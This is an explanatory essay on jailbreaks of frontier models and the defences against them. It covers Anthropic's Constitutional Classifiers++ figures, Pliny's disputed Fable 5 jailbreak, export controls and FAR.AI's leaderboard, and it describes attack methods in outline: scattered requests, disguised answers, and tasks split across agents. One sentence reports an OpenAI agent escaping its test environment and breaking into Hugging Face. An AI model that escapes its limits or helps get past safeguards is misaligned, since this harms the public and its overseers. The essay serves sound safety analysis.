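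Pliny would focus safety efforts on the systems around a model. In its contract work, his group looks for holes in those systems, such as a way for an AI agent to leak someone's credit card details, and recommends fixing the system before retraining the model. He also described a danger that filters are poorly suited to catch, in which one jailbroken model splits a malicious job into small tasks and gives them to other agents, none of which has enough information to refuse. John V said Pliny had warned of this about eleven months before Anthropic reported a real case.

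When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore combines the classifiers with refusal training, later review of how people use the model, and retraining when someone finds a gap. Anthropic now also keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

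This position would fail if jailbreaks took little effort, if they spread faster than Anthropic could respond, or if attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere, but a single jailbreak does not refute it.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's own tests give the most detailed figures on how much effort a successful jailbreak takes. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described Constitutional Classifiers++, a redesign prompted by weaknesses in the 2025 system. Attackers had scattered harmful requests through harmless-looking text. They had also made the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the old output filter didn't check. The researchers replaced both filters with a single "exchange classifier", which checks Claude's answer as it is being written, together with the preceding conversation.

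This worked better but took 50% more computing power to run, so they split the job into two stages. The first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more computing power. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can raise many false alarms without disrupting users. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final decision gave nearly equal weight to the probe's score and the second classifier's.

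A vulnerability counts as high-risk here if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal figures come from real traffic.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
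| First two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, and no attack answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an undefended model. That is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final version were no better per attempt than the 2025 design, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would still have split at least this favourably about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer versions gives stronger evidence of improvement, since chance alone would produce a split at least as favourable about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations treat all attempts as equal, although Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some rounds.

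The filters could still be beaten, and the reported times range from about two-thirds of a 40-hour working week to two and a half weeks. Four attacks on the 2025 design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. The one attack that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find and did not get every question answered. The experts from outside the bounty found their universal jailbreaks in the first two-stage version.

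Anthropic reported that the new system's refusal rate was 87% lower than the original's, at 0.05% compared with the 0.38% it had measured in early 2025. But the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when retested, which makes the drop about a third. The saving in computing power is more impressive. The new system adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the original added 23.7%.

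### Fable 5 and Pliny's claim to have broken it

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The claim appears in the cyberattack section of its launch statement, so it is not evidence about chemical or biological weapons. In the same paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Each request was a single message, though, and the attacks that worry Anthropic usually take longer.

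Within days Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he used several AI agents to prompt it. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and of what he said were the model's hidden standing instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is a long-known weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. It added that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The outputs that Fable 5 did not produce probably came from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when Fable 5's classifiers detect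 a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If so, screenshots of those answers would show that the classifiers had worked.

No independent party settled whether Pliny had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that the full technical record was not public and that neither side's position had outside verification. The February 2025 challenge, by contrast, had fixed questions and one grader for everybody. This time Pliny chose which answers to show, and Anthropic, with a product to protect, decided how dangerous they were. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the bypass as a fact, but his post was too short to discuss how useful the outputs would be to an attacker.

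Both statements can be true because they apply different standards. Pliny describes a jailbreak as getting around any guardrails, classifiers or instructions that keep users from the output they want. Anthropic's launch statement defines a universal jailbreak as something that lets a person use the model as if it had no safeguards. Someone can talk a model out of many refusals without getting past its weapons filter. The published evidence supports Pliny's claim only by the weaker standard. It does not show that he would have failed to meet the stricter one, and neither could a bounty that ended before the launch.

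### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the launch, following the Amazon researchers' report, the US imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. None of the main accounts connects Pliny with the report. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 code containing known or planted flaws, and that the model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned the repairs, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the patches.

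Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, points out that this could still worry a government because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the same output. Moussouris considered it ordinary defensive work and argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

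The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Wired reported that the White House wanted all jailbreaks blocked. No developer has shown that it can meet that standard, and Anthropic wrote that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that models of this class were good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order took tools away from defenders.

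The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this trade-off, saying any fix would weaken the model for defenders. The episode also supports part of Anthropic's case, since the company fixed a specific gap in under three weeks. However, it had unusual help, because it already knew the technique, the finder cooperated, and the government gave the problem its full attention.

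### How much effort an attack takes now

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, has tested several companies' safeguards against the same attacks. Its co-founder Adam Gleave explained the results in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His team built about 1,500 attacks by combining public jailbreaks with a few of its own, and called an attack universal if it drew detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one field of harm. None of the attacks was universal against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds were against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these cost under $300 in usage fees to find.

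FAR.AI's test did not include attackers who adjust their approach after every refusal, so Gleave presents it as a minimum that any released model should pass. A determined expert who does adapt can still break the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gleave estimates that this would take weeks.

Gleave worked on attacks of this kind for a decade, and for most of that time he thought the problem was unsolvable. He now believes defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful request over many turns. The attacker has to get the model to understand the harmful aim and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. This is the best reply to Pliny's view that the attack surface is endless. There may be endless ways to ask, but a successful attack has to produce dangerous content in a form the attacker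 can use, and a filter can look for that.

The reply is weaker where harmful and harmless work look alike. A recipe for a nerve agent is recognisable in almost any setting, but code that reads files on a remote machine could be used to back them up or to steal them. Gleave is pessimistic about such dual-use requests, and Pliny's example of a job divided among many agents relies on the same ambiguity.

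Successful jailbreaks may also be more useful to attackers than they used to be. Disguising the conversation used to make a model's scientific answers much less accurate, and in a study from ETH Zurich, accuracy fell by up to 92% in a model trained to refuse mathematics. Gleave cites newer work by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic in which this loss nearly disappears in recent models, and he advises developers not to rely on it.

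Someone who spends weeks finding a jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret. The podcast's notes compare such jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic can retrain its classifiers only against attacks it learns of, so its monitoring matters more as jailbreaks get rarer. The monitoring also has gaps. Gleave considers account bans weak because resellers offer cheap replacement accounts, and he said everyone he knows in China has a Claude account although Anthropic blocks users there. He would require a minimum deposit, which would make losing an account expensive without requiring proof of identity.

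### Switching to another model

The gap between companies' safeguards is the strongest support for Pliny's view. Someone who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 can try a commercial rival that FAR.AI broke hundreds of times, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, and no company monitors how they use it.

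Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 resisted attacks on biological questions notably well but did much worse on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. Gleave attributes this to companies having started with biology, where the line between safe and dangerous is also clearer. International treaties already name the chemical weapons agents, and the sensitive part is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first version of its leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, so its estimate of a few hours for those models is not broken down by subject.

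The February 2025 challenge was about chemistry, the field where switching to another model now looks easiest. Switching takes less skill than jailbreaking Claude, so the argument applies to the novice Anthropic has in mind as well as the experienced attacker Pliny has in mind.

Claude's filter prevents very little if attackers can switch to a weaker model that answers the question well enough. If only the strongest models can help, the filter delays attackers until less guarded models catch up. In a biology example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, so an attacker who needed that ability would lose something by switching. In cybersecurity the delay may be short, since Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match these models within months.

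Dangerous people may also not always switch. Gleave mentions Cambridge research that found Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells trained each other in jailbreaking. This suggests at least some of them were still running into guardrails and thought it worth learning to get past them. The example counts against whichever safeguards they beat, but also against the idea that guardrails are irrelevant to real attackers.

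If one company's filter achieves little because its rivals' filters are weak, as Pliny argues, it would achieve more if the rivals improved theirs. Gleave thinks that if every US developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A filter like Anthropic's can't protect a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. For open-weight models, Gleave favours leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

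### What the filters cost, and the work outside the model

Pliny's complaint about lost capability conflates two kinds of safeguard. Training a model to refuse changes the model and may make it duller in the way he describes. With a separate classifier, the model stays the same, but some users' requests are blocked or downgraded.

Fable 5's safeguards seriously inconvenienced some people at launch. More than 95% of sessions ran without interruption, but most requests about biology or chemistry went to the weaker Opus 4.8, including Gleave's question about how sake is fermented. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these biology diversions by about 85%. Anthropic had said from the start that it accepted overly broad filters so it could release the model sooner.

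In cybersecurity, blocking requests can make people less safe. Moussouris complained in July 2026 of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". In another case, one of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleave says OpenAI's investigators had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help with the analysis.

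Pliny's preference for fixing the surrounding system is also most convincing here. People can patch software, rewrite it in safer languages and in some cases prove it free of certain errors, though Gleave warns that hospitals that take more than a year to install a patch will not cope. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between, because export controls and supplier checks make the ingredients harder to get, whatever information a chatbot provides.
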